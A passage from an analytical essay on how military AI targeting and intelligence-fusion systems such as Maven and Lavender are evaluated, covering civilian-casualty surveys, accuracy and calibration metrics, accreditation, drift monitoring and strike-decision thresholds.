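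The number of wrecks found is a minimum for the number of tanks destroyed, and pilots' claims tend to exaggerate it, so the real figure probably lies between the two. Counting the tanks Yugoslavia had before and after the war would test both figures, since a tank that somebody towed away and scrapped would be missing from the second count.

### A ground survey in Iraq

Casualty records, unlike wreck counts, can be used to check whether a strike hit the right people. For *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation, Khan and Gopal (2017) surveyed American-led strikes against the Islamic State (ISIS) in three areas of Iraq that it had held, the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara and the Aden neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites hit from the air while ISIS held each area, including those of strikes that nobody had complained about, which avoids the error of checking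 only flagged cases.

At each site they interviewed witnesses, searched for bomb fragments, compared satellite images from before and after, and looked for signs of fighters such as weapons or literature. They mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived and confirmed every allegation with local officials, security forces or health workers.

They also had to find out whose aircraft had struck, because Iraq's air force was bombing too. Air Force analysts in Qatar compared the 103 sites with the coalition's strike log and called a site a probable coalition strike if the log recorded a strike within 50 metres of it.

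| Limit for a match | Sites matched | Sites where civilians died | Civilians killed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 30 | 6 (20%) | 21 |
| 600 m | 65 | 15 (23%) | 54 |

According to the coalition's own data, 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. The survey's rate of about one in five is 31 times as high. That rate is based on six of 30 sites, a small sample, but even the low end of its plausible range, about 8%, is 12 times the official rate.

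The gap's exact size is less certain than its existence. All three areas were built up, while the official figure covers the whole country, including strikes on open ground with few civilians. But Khan and Gopal think their sample was conservative because it left out western Mosul and any strike after December 2016, when a rule change let more ground commanders call in strikes. Before they published, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's former commander, had argued that outside critics relied on scant reports from questionable sources. That was a fair concern about counts made from a distance, but it applies less to Khan and Gopal, who visited the sites.

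The survey also showed that the official log was a poor reference. The log had no strike within 600 metres of Qaiyara's water plant, but the coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on it. A bridge in the town was a similar case, and a spokesman said that only one of several strikes within an hour had been logged. The coalition often rejected allegations because it had no record of a strike nearby, so gaps in the log led to findings that no harm had occurred.

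One strike they investigated outside the sample destroyed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul in September 2015 and killed four members of the family. The coalition's inquiry suggests that an intelligence source had confused the houses with a neighbouring compound that ISIS had once occupied. A drone then filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days and recorded no clearly hostile activity. The targeting staff saw men opening a gate, but no weapons and no women outdoors, and took all of this as consistent with a headquarters.

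The footage was just as consistent with a family home, since women in ISIS territory seldom went out and most of it was filmed in the afternoon heat. It therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed the estimate. Nearly six weeks after the strike, an internal assessment found the report of civilian deaths credible, but an "administrative oversight" kept the deaths out of the public tally for more than a year.

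### Maven in Somalia

The US military began using Maven's computer vision in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

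| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Airwars compiles these records from local news, social media, other organisations' accounts and official statements, and grades how well the sources support each incident. The records are independent of Maven, but they are not as good as visiting the sites, and incidents that nobody reported are missing.

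Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a gap this large would appear about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

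The before-and-after comparison can't show whether Maven caused any of this. The Pentagon doesn't disclose which strikes used it, and other things changed at about the same time. The Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities in 2017, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increased its use of private contractors. The Nation's *Death From Above* dates the designation to about three months into Trump's term, so the "before" period includes some eight months under the new rules. A rise that began in those months would suggest that the rules caused it, not Maven.

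Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. But the same data can't rule out a modest benefit that looser rules concealed. To find out, analysts would need a list of which strikes used Maven, so that they could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules.

Official figures are little help in establishing ground truth. By late 2025 US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated 91 to 167. The Airwars estimate counts only the 37 of 99 alleged incidents that US forces confirmed or that had fair support. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI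 Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon has cut key civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database. Without such records, it will be harder for anyone, including the Pentagon, to learn how often its newer systems are wrong.

### The vehicle at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. By Manson's account, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press, about 300 metres from the raid, when helicopters fired on them. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released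 the results.

Nobody seems to dispute that there was a vehicle, so someone scoring Maven on detections would count a success, perhaps an impressive one, since people had missed it. The dispute is about who was inside and whether they were a threat. Nobody can settle that from a record of correct detections, because it covers objects and not the situation.

Even the link between the two accounts is an association, because Manson describes a detection, Barakat describes an attack, and Shabibi treats the vehicle as the same one because the place and time fit. Shabibi is probably right, but the evidence that could confirm the link, such as the aircraft's video, isn't public. Until it is, an evaluator should record the case as disputed. Recording it as a correct strike because the military rejected the claim would repeat the mistake at El Buur, and recording it as a proven error would ignore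 whatever the unreleased review found. Leaving it out would make the record look better than it is, because disputed cases are the most likely to include errors.

### Events from the news

The same problem arises in conflict-event datasets, which cover thousands of small events that nobody will ever inspect. Some, like ACLED, rely on human coders who read reports and apply written rules. Others, including the large datasets GDELT and ICEWS, used software to extract who did what to whom from news stories.

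In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Wei Wang and colleagues compared automatic and human-coded datasets of protests and found that they seldom agreed. When the researchers followed GDELT's links back to the news stories, only about a fifth of the working links led to a report of a real protest. They also found problems with duplicate records.

Language models read much better than those programs, which relied largely on word patterns. But Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith found in *Codebook LLMs* (2024) that fairly small open models had trouble following political scientists' coding rules for protests and political violence. Training the models on human-coded examples improved the results substantially. Larger models do well when the question is clear, as they did on the forecasting questions described earlier. Coding rules are often less clear, and whether a crowd outside a ministry counts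 as a protest or a queue may depend on a definition several pages long.

As with those questions, the scores measure agreement with people who read the same news, so the software and the human coders will both miss an attack that no journalist reported. Two separately compiled lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing:

estimated total = events on list A × events on list B / events on both

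Suppose a dataset built from national newspapers lists 60 attacks, local monitors list 50, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. The two lists together contain 80 different attacks, so about 20 are missing from both.

This works only if the lists are independent and correctly matched. Shared sources make the record look more complete than it is. If the monitors took many of their entries from the same newspapers, the overlap might be 45, the estimated total would fall to 67, and only two attacks would seem to be missing. Failed matches make the record look less complete than it is. If software failed to match 10 of the 30 shared attacks, the estimate would rise to 150.

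## Scoring a system and approving it for use

Once evaluators have cases with known outcomes, they can match the system's events to the real ones and count its mistakes. The rule for what counts as a match affects every score. If the system places a real convoy on the right road but two hours too late, that is one success under a loose rule and two mistakes under a strict one, a missed convoy and an invented one.

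### Precision, recall and rare targets

Suppose 25 convoys crossed the bridge in a month. The system reported 30 crossings, and 20 of them match real ones.

precision = right detections / all detections = 20/30 = 67%

recall = real events found / all real events = 20/25 = 80%

Engineers can usually raise precision by giving up some recall, or the reverse. If they make the system require stronger evidence before it reports a convoy, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more convoys. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. It weights them equally, which rarely suits military use, where a miss may waste an hour but a false alarm may get a family killed.

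Like the informant's share of true reports, precision depends on how common the targets are. Take a town of 1,000 buildings, 20 of them military, and a system that finds 90% of the military ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 18 military buildings and 49 others:

precision = 18 / (18 + 49) = 27%

| Military buildings per 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
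| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |

Testers often make targets half of a test set so that they have enough targets and non-targets. In such a test, 95% of the same software's alarms would be correct, compared with 27% in the town. For 90% of its alarms in the town to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about two of the 980 other buildings, or 0.2% instead of 5%.

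Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even less useful when targets are rare. The system's accuracy in the town is 95%, since it is right about 18 military buildings and 931 others, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

### Errors of place and time

Suppose five estimates of a convoy's position are off by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 900 m. The mean error is 200 m and the median is 30 m. Armies often report the median, called circular error probable, and it describes typical errors fairly well. But an officer who plans to fire on the position also needs to know about the 900 m error. An error that large probably comes from matching data to the wrong convoy, which a better sensor won't fix.

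For times, the direction of the error matters too. Errors of 10 minutes early, 5 minutes early and 15 minutes late average zero, but their average size is 10 minutes. Both figures help because a constant delay is easy to correct. For instance, software that records the time of a post as the time of the event will nearly always be late.

The optimal subpattern assignment metric, or OSPA, combines errors of position, missed events and invented ones in a single distance. Dominic Schuhmacher, Ba-Tuong Vo and Ba-Ngu Vo published it in 2008. It pairs the real events with the reported ones so that the total distance is as small as possible, and counts any distance above a chosen cutoff c as c. Each event left without a partner also costs c:

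OSPA = (sum of the paired distances + c × events left over) / number of events in the larger set

The full version raises the distances to a power before adding them, so that large errors weigh more.

Suppose there are three real convoys. System A reports four, three of them 1, 2 and 3 km from the real ones and the fourth invented. System B reports only two, each 1 km off. With a cutoff of 10 km, A scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 10) / 4 = 4 km and B scores (1 + 1 + 10) / 3 = 4 km. Other cutoffs give other rankings:

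| Cutoff | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 2.5 km | 2.0 km |
| 10 km | 4.0 km | 4.0 km |
| 20 km | 6.5 km | 7.3 km |

A lower score is better, so the first row favors system B. OSPA also penalizes an invented event as much as a missed one, whereas the evaluators of the nuclear-test software weighted a miss about ten times as heavily. OSPA is reasonable for comparing versions of one system, but anyone deciding whether to trust the system should also ask for the misses, the invented events and the distances separately.

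### Calibration and the Brier score

If a system assigns a 90% probability to each of 100 claims and 70 of them prove true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. Evaluators check calibration by grouping claims with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with the share of its claims that proved true.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose a system gave 0.9 and 0.8 to two claims that proved true and 0.7 to one that proved false:

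Brier score = (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.18

A perfect Brier score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. At the bridge, where convoys cross on 20% of mornings, a forecaster who says "20%" every day scores 0.16. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which mornings a convoy will cross. On the back road, where the usual rate is 2%, saying "2%" every day scores about 0.02. A Brier score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score for always stating the usual rate.

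An experimental US Air Force targeting program was badly calibrated. Air Force Times reports that in 2021 it was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but gave a confidence of 90%. If it stated 90% every time, its Brier score was about 0.61, more than three times as bad as the 0.19 it would have scored by stating 25% every time. An analyst who multiplied its stated odds of 9 to 1 into an estimate would have done worse than one who ignored the program.

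### What a sample can prove

If a system is right in 270 of 300 randomly chosen cases, its true rate is probably close to 90%, within this margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 3.4 points

A slightly better formula, Wilson's, gives a range of 86% to 93%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 cases.

A system that makes no errors in 300 test cases could still have an error rate of about 1%, because one with that rate would get through 300 cases without a mistake 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). After a test with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

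These ranges are often too narrow in practice because the cases are not independent. Suppose the 300 cases are frames from ten drone videos, 30 from each. If the correlation between errors within a video is 0.5, the formula for the effective number of estimates gives about two independent cases per video, or about 19 in total. The range is then roughly 70% to 97%. A good overall score is also weak evidence about performance on any small group within the test. If only 10 of the 300 cases were at night and the system got 9 right, its rate at night could be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

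When many models are scored on one test, the best model's score overstates how good it is. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021 and 2022. If 1,500 models were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, the best score on a test of 300 images would be about 69% by luck alone. The review doesn't describe how the project chose, but scoring the chosen algorithms again on images that weren't used to choose them would correct the exaggeration.

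### The 90% figure for Lavender

One of the best-known accuracy figures in this field comes from a sample of about this size. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

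If the account is right, the staff sampled people the system had already marked, so the 90% is a precision and does not measure how many fighters Lavender missed. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* puts the list at 37,000 people at one point. At 90%, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly, though a sample of 300 would be compatible with anywhere from 2,600 to 5,100 errors. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 errors would mean the system wrongly marked only about one in 600 of those who were not fighters, a rate that sounds low for a classifier but still leaves a tenth of the list wrong.

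The sample's result also applies only to the version of the list it was drawn from. +972's sources said that the army raised and lowered the threshold for marking somebody. Suppose that 20,000 people were on the list, 90% of them correctly marked, and that a lower threshold added 17,000 people, 60% of them correctly marked. Only 76% of the whole list would then be correct, and nobody would know without a new sample.

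The definition of "correct" matters at least as much. Hamas governed Gaza, and one officer told +972 that the training data had included civil defence workers. A person can be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter or a lawful target. If one in five of the people scored as correct had only civilian jobs, the share of fighters on the list would be 72%. The checkers may also have judged membership from the same phone data and files that the system used, in which case the figure partly measures the system's agreement with its own sources.

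### The published Maven figures

The most quoted numbers for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times' summary of the report, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, falling to less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with an overall 84% for human analysts.

The task was recognising objects in images, such as deciding whether a shape is a tank. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a think-tank report, describes this as Maven's original core function, and CSIS separates the detection models from the Maven Smart System platform that uses them. The 60% figure applies to the models. It doesn't measure whether the platform matched reports correctly, whether a building was still in military use, or whether a strike hit the right target.

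People often read a detection score as targeting accuracy. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* presents 60% as Maven's "overall targeting accuracy" in the Iran war and concludes that two in five of its targets contained serious errors. But the 60% is a detection score from two years before the war. People can also reject mistaken detections before they become targets, which would make the targets more accurate than the detections, while records may be out of date, which would make them less accurate. We can't tell from the 60% which effect is larger.

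Even as a measure of recognition, the number is ambiguous, because it could be precision, recall or the share of correct labels among objects already found. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that Maven's algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, says that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The trials may have been in different places, but both numbers could be right even for the same trial. A program that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also flags 100 things that aren't vehicles has a recall of 80%, and 56% of its detections are wrong.

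A model's average score depends on the conditions in the test. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. A model that scores 70% in familiar conditions and 30% elsewhere would average 60% on a test where three quarters of the images show familiar conditions, and 50% on a test where half do. An overall score is hard to use without knowing the mix of conditions.

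According to the same review, Maven still made ten wrong detections per square kilometre assessed long after it reached Ukraine. If there was one real vehicle per square kilometre and the software found 70% of them, a 100 km² search would produce 70 right detections and 1,000 wrong ones, a precision of 6.5%. The real density isn't public, and a later filter may have removed many of the errors before anyone saw them.

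Individual successes can't establish a system's miss rate. In one case an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view before a drone strike, and Maven, given the same video afterwards, found him in under a second. Nobody has published how often Maven missed people like him in other videos.

There seems to be no public figure newer than the 60% figure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which built Maven's detection models, says it has improved them to "meet or exceed" human performance, but its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* gives no score and describes no test. CSIS says that by all accounts the platform has improved dramatically since 2024, but it gives no accuracy figure. The models have almost certainly improved in that time, as computer vision has generally, so 60% is a poor estimate of Maven's accuracy today.

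### Tests that are specific to fusion

If 84% and 60% are the shares of objects that analysts and Maven each find, together they might find 94%, provided their misses are independent. If Maven finds nothing that the analysts overlook, together they find 84% and the software adds only speed. Separate scores can't show which is true, so evaluators have to score the analysts, Maven and the combination on the same cases.

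Suppose a drone and an informant each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and software combines their answers:

| | Cases | Drone right | Informant right | Combined answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | 800 | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| Sources conflict | 200 | 120 | 80 | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 860 (86%) | 920 (92%) |

Here the combined answer beats the best single source by two points. Evaluators must compare it with the best source because beating the average of the sources is easy. They should choose that source using cases outside the comparison, so that luck doesn't inflate its score.

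**How often does it overturn a correct answer?** Suppose the software corrected the drone in 40 cases and wrongly overruled it in 20. It then overturned 2.2% of the drone's 900 right answers. Testing the 60 changed cases is also statistically better than comparing 92% with 90%. If the drone and the software were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The 20 wrongly overruled cases are worth examining individually, because an organisation without the software would have got them right.

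On the 200 cases where the sources conflict, the software is right in 140, or 70%, with a plausible range of 63% to 76%. Always believing the drone would give 60%. The software might gain its extra ten points by trusting the informant at night, when the drone is weak. But a user who has heard the overall score of 92% will expect far too much on the conflicting cases, where help is most useful. The overall score can also rise just because the system takes in more easy cases.

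Calibration also needs to be measured separately for cases where the sources agree and cases where they conflict. If the software gives every answer a confidence of about 92%, it is calibrated on average, but it is too cautious when the sources agree, where 97.5% of its answers are right, and much too confident when they conflict.

### Who approves these systems

According to the public record, different offices in the United States check different parts of a system. The NGA accredits models that analyse imagery. In 2024 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot to standardise this accreditation. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reports his explanation that positive identification decides whether the country has to apologise. The pilot was to cover both traditional computer vision and generative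 AI, with more emphasis on visual models than on language models.

NGA (2024) says accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". Accreditation therefore means that a model's makers built and tested it properly. It doesn't guarantee any particular precision, or good results on terrain where the makers never tried the model. According to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, the agency invited companies into a 90-day accreditation campaign in 2026, and accredited models count as vetted for operational use and may have an advantage in winning contracts. None of these descriptions covers the step that combines imagery with intercepts, human reports and stored records.

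The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), would be the natural office to test the whole system. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has entries for an older joint command-and-control system and for the Army's command-post software, but it does not list Maven among its department-wide or Army programs. Testers may still have evaluated Maven in secret or under another heading. Later reports may include Maven now that it is a program with its own budget line.

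The office also plans to overhaul its test policy, to draw on data from contractors' tests and early use, and to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. These changes should reveal faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix, but they may make testing less independent, because contractors choose the conditions of their own tests. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025) argued that the department had done little to identify, understand and reduce AI errors systematically, and that its efforts were not on course to produce tools for predicting the effects of AI decisions in combat.

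Weapons face stricter rules. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and new tests after changes to them. It excludes other systems, so software that only gives recommendations to people appears to fall outside it. That boundary is not firm, because the directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds possible targets and shows them to an operator who chooses. Maven's software does this too, and officers can order strikes through the platform. Kraus writes that General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use for Ukraine, agreed that it is a weapons system. If the Pentagon classified it that way, the directive's testing rules would apply. The review by senior officials probably would not, since the directive requires that only for weapons that select targets themselves.

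International law has a similar gap. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software counts as a means or method of warfare, and neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol.

NATO and Britain have written rules for AI that apply whether or not a system counts as a weapon. NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing within well-defined uses over a system's whole life. The British defence ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, issued in November 2024, covers AI across defence. Neither document sets a minimum precision or recall, so someone still has to decide what score is good enough for each use.

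### Re-testing after updates

When the war in Ukraine began, Maven's models performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes American staff asking companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. A 90-day accreditation is too slow for overnight retraining. An organisation could instead approve the procedure in advance, including a fixed set of checked cases and a pass mark, and start using any new version the same day it passes.

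The total score is not enough for this check. If the old version is right in 270 of 300 cases and the new one in 276, the score has risen from 90% to 92%, but the new version may have corrected 20 old errors and made 14 new ones. If 12 of those 14 are buildings under snow, nobody should use it in winter. Evaluators also need to replace some of the cases regularly, because engineers who keep adjusting their models to pass the same 300 will end up with models that do well on those cases but may not do well on others.

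A new source, a reworded prompt or an updated register can change a system's answers, just as a new model can, so each is a reason to test again. In the experiments on double counting, the same instruction helped one language model and harmed others. Moving to a new region also changes the results, even if the software stays the same, as it did between Afghanistan and the Philippines.

### Monitoring in use

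Manson also mentions drift, the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate over time. This usually happens because the world changes while the model stays the same. In Ukraine, for example, the algorithms struggled to recognise tanks that had lost their turrets.

To detect drift, an organisation can check a random sample of the system's answers each week against what really happened. Suppose it approved the system at an error rate of 10% and checks 100 answers a week. By chance, it would see 18 or more errors in about one week in 100, so 18 is a sensible alarm level that would produce a false alarm roughly every two years. If the true error rate doubled to 20%, the alarm would have a 73% chance of going off in the first week. The sample has to include both flagged and unflagged cases.

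Scoring a system in use requires a record of when people used it. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that an official praised AI's help in finding targets for American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, but that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. Without that record, nobody can trace an error back to the software. A useful record would include the version of each model, the reports behind the answer, the stated probability, what the user decided and what turned out to be true.

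Users' approval is a poor substitute for the last item. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm one detection after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A high acceptance rate could mean that the detections were right or that he had stopped checking. Evaluators can tell the difference by slipping in detections they know are wrong. If users accept 30 of 50 planted errors, their approval of the other detections is weak evidence of accuracy.

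Forecasts are harder to monitor, because a warning can change both what happens and what people record. *Raven Sentry* describes a system in Afghanistan that combined environmental data, imagery, news and social media posts to predict which areas insurgents might attack, so that analysts would concentrate on them. Analysts who watch an area closely will notice more small attacks there, which makes the forecast look better than it was. If troops move in and the insurgents stay away, the forecast looks worse than it was. Evaluators could leave a few random warnings unsent and compare the outcomes, but commanders are unlikely to accept that when lives are at risk. It would be easier to score the forecasts only on attacks so large that somebody would have recorded them anyway.

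The test office wants programs to build diagnostics into their software so that faults show up early, but somebody then has to act on those faults. Before approving a system, an organisation should write down what result will lead it to suspend the system, such as 18 errors in a weekly check of 100, and who has the authority to suspend it during a war.

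## Deciding whether to act on one result

A system that passes every test can still be wrong about a particular building. Whoever decides whether to strike that building has to weigh how likely the system's answer is to be right against how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the answer is right, C1 the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and C2 the cost of holding back when the answer was right. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of holding back is p × C2. Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which works out as:

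act if p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed one, the probability that the assessment is correct must exceed 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%, to justify a strike. Equivalently, the odds that it is correct must exceed C1/C2, where C1 is the harm from a wrong strike and C2 is the harm from a missed one.

| How bad a wrong strike is, compared with a missed one | Threshold | Combined likelihood ratio needed, starting from 20% |
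|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 4 |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | 36 |
| 99 times as bad | 99% | 396 |
| 999 times as bad | 99.9% | 3,996 |

The post and the satellite image at the bridge had a combined ratio of 36, which only just reaches the second row.

The harm from striking wrongly or from holding back depends on the target. Wrongly striking trucks on an empty road may kill two drivers, while wrongly striking a building in a town may kill a hundred people. Holding back does more harm if the target is a missile launcher about to fire at a city than if it is a depot that will still be there next week. A single confidence threshold for every target a system proposes will therefore be too low for some and too high for others.

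The rule compares only striking and not striking, but an officer can often look again. If a target is 95% likely to be genuine and a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed one, striking now has an expected loss equal to 4.95 missed strikes, compared with 0.95 for holding back. A drone that is right 95% of the time can then check the target. The probability rises to 99.7% if the drone confirms the target and falls to 50% if it doesn't. Striking only after confirmation reduces the expected loss to about 0.3. The extra look is worthwhile if the flight and the delay together do less harm than about two thirds of a missed strike.

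The probability also has to cover everything the strike depends on. If there is a 99% chance that the coordinates are right, a 97% chance that the building is still in military use and a 98% chance that the unit is inside today, and these are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 94%.

### Who sets the costs

Political leaders and commanders decide how bad each kind of error is, and usually express this in words, such as the "near certainty" that American rules have required for some strikes. An officer who reads that phrase as 95% treats a wrong strike as 19 times as bad as a missed one, and an officer who reads it as 99% treats it as 99 times as bad. The captains in Samet's study differed by more than that in the probabilities they assigned to "fairly reliable".

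A commander can also write down a numerical confidence threshold before a mission. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a mission for which the commander sets the area, the rules of engagement, the kinds of target, the confidence thresholds and the conditions for aborting. Other people can examine and dispute a written threshold much more easily than an operator's sense of being sure enough.

The US military used to set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed a more senior officer's approval. The Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Defense Daily, argued that without such a number nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon responds that its method for estimating civilian harm is rigorous and regularly updated.

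Even with a cut-off value, C1 would need separate thought. The value limits civilian deaths near a correctly identified target. If the target is wrong, everyone inside may be a civilian, and the estimate may have counted none of them.

### When the stated probability is wrong

The threshold rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a system's answers at 99% are right 90% of the time, and a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed one. Acting on 100 such answers leads to 10 wrong strikes, which are as bad as 990 missed ones, while ignoring them leads to 90 missed strikes. Following the rule is therefore 11 times as bad as not using the system.

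Good calibration on average does not prevent this, because a high threshold selects the system's worst overestimates. In the town with 20 military buildings among 1,000, if the system gives a probability above 99% to 10 of the military buildings and to 1% of the 980 civilian ones, about 20 buildings pass the threshold and about half of them are civilian.

Evaluators therefore need to check the answers near the threshold separately. For answers stated at 99%, that takes about 300 checked cases without an error. Few organisations are likely to have that many for one kind of target, and without them a stated 99% is not enough to justify a strike.

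### What to ask about a single answer

In an invented example, a system gives a 97% probability that a building houses an army unit, in a district where one building in 20 does. An officer can't check that figure on its own, but she can ask what produced it.

| Question | What she finds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources? | A register entry (ratio 20), an image analyst's label (8) and a radio bearing (4) | 97% |
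| How old are they? | The register entry rests on an image from eight years ago, which cuts its ratio to about 7.5 | 93% |
| How independent are they? | The image analyst took the label from the register, so its ratio is 1 | 61% |
| What contradicts the answer? | A local directory lists a clinic at the address, which is five times as probable if there is no unit there | 24% |

The sources were on the screen from the start, and answering the first three questions required no new intelligence. The directory entry was probably in the system too, but a rule that the register overrides other records had kept it out of the estimate. It is therefore useful to ask for rejected reports as well as accepted ones.

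Next she should ask what evidence would change the answer. The 95% reliable drone could raise the probability from 24% to 86% or lower it to about 2%. One flight could therefore rule out the strike but not justify it at a 99% threshold. If no available observation could bring the estimate across the threshold, more collection will only delay the decision. If no observation could lower the estimate either, the system is probably not using new evidence.

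The last question is whether the case resembles the ones in the system's tests. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to ask what the system is meant for, whether its training data support its conclusions and how its operators understand its output. In their example, software that finds flooded buildings from the air may do well in Houston and badly in Russia or Germany. Operators can't always tell that performance has dropped. The question is harder to answer for a general chatbot, because people will use it for tasks that nobody tested. In the invented case, if evaluators tested the system only on rural bases and the building is in a city, all the ratios in the table are doubtful, including the ones that lowered the estimate.

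Some questions can't be answered well no matter how good the data are. Probasco and colleagues compare them to predicting the toss of a fair coin, where a million past tosses don't help. Data can show where a convoy is now, but where it will be tomorrow may depend on a decision its commander hasn't made.

### Formal checks before a strike

The US military has a written procedure for asking some of these questions. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), vetting is a vote by intelligence agencies on whether the information about a target is accurate. They check nine things: the target's name, location, function, description, role, significance and component parts, the expected effect of attacking it, and the sources for this information.

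Each agency judges only what its own kind of intelligence covers, and can vote to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. An agency must abstain if it has no expertise or intelligence of its own on the target, which helps prevent double counting. If an agency doesn't reply, the command can't record that as an abstention and must tell the commander that the vote is missing, but the target can still go ahead.

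Agencies normally have 10 working days to answer, or 48 hours if the command can justify the urgency. A vetting session should cover about 20 targets. At that rate, the 13,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 38 days of the Iran war would have needed 650 sessions, or about 17 a day. Commands can ask for larger sessions and can vet many targets before a war, but the procedure was clearly designed for a slower pace.

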